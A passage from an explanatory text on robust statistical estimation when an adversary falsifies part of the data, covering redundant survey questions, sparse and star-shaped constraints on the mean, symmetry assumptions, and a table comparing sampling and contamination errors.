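The unavoidable error is lower if the answers are redundant. Suppose all the answers are linear functions of a smaller number of underlying opinions, and let m be the smallest number of questions whose deletion would make some information about those opinions unrecoverable. Liu and colleagues prove that the best possible error is then of order ρd/m, measured in standard deviations of the data. If the 100 questions consist of ten groups of ten, and all questions in a group measure the same opinion, then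 m = 10 and the error falls from about 0.1 to 0.01. An adversary who wants to hide a change must falsify many answers in the same group, because the remaining answers would otherwise be inconsistent with it.

To benefit from this, the statistician has to repair the records before averaging them. If entries are missing and the formulas are known, this only requires solving linear equations. If the adversary has replaced entries with false values, finding them is computationally intractable in general. Asking users the same thing ten times also takes more of their time, and an attacker with an account can give the same false answer every time. The protection is more useful when different parties supply different parts of a record. If a hospital combines test results from several laboratories, an attacker inside one laboratory cannot alter the others' results.

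### Constraints on honest data

Knowing more about the honest data always rules out some possible explanations, but it may not rule out the pairs that the adversary uses. For example, if the mean is sparse, with at most 100 of its million coordinates nonzero, sampling error falls because the statistician has far fewer numbers to estimate. But the contamination error stays the same, because the two-point argument needs only two possible means a short distance apart, and two sparse means can differ in a single coordinate.

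Peng and colleagues prove this for a large class of constraints. They assume that the set of possible means is star-shaped, meaning that it contains a point that can be joined to any other point in the set by a straight line that stays inside the set. Every convex set is star-shaped, and so is the set of sparse vectors. A star-shaped set of diameter D contains a line segment of length at least D/3, and the adversary can choose both means on that segment. With enough data, the error for bounded variance is therefore of order σ√ε or D, whichever is smaller. For example, if an adversary can move an average by only 0.1, knowing that the average lies between 5 and 7 does not help.

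The contamination error falls from order σ√ε to order σε if the scatter of the honest data is symmetric or has a known distribution. The table compares the effect of symmetry with that of sparsity, where the mean has at most 100 nonzero coordinates. It assumes ten million users, a million questions, σ = 1 and 1 percent false data, and ignores constants.

| What the statistician knows | Sampling error | Contamination error | Larger of the two |
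|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded variance only | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Mean is sparse | 0.012 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Scatter is symmetric | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.012 |

Assuming symmetry alone does not visibly reduce the total error here, because sampling error is larger than contamination error. If the mean is also known to be sparse, symmetry reduces the total error by a factor of about eight.

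Honest data may not be symmetric even if a developer assumes they are. In the earlier example of skewed repair costs, a platform that assumed symmetry and reported the median would be off by $80, while an attacker with 1 percent of the accounts could force an error of only about $10 under the weaker assumption of bounded variance.
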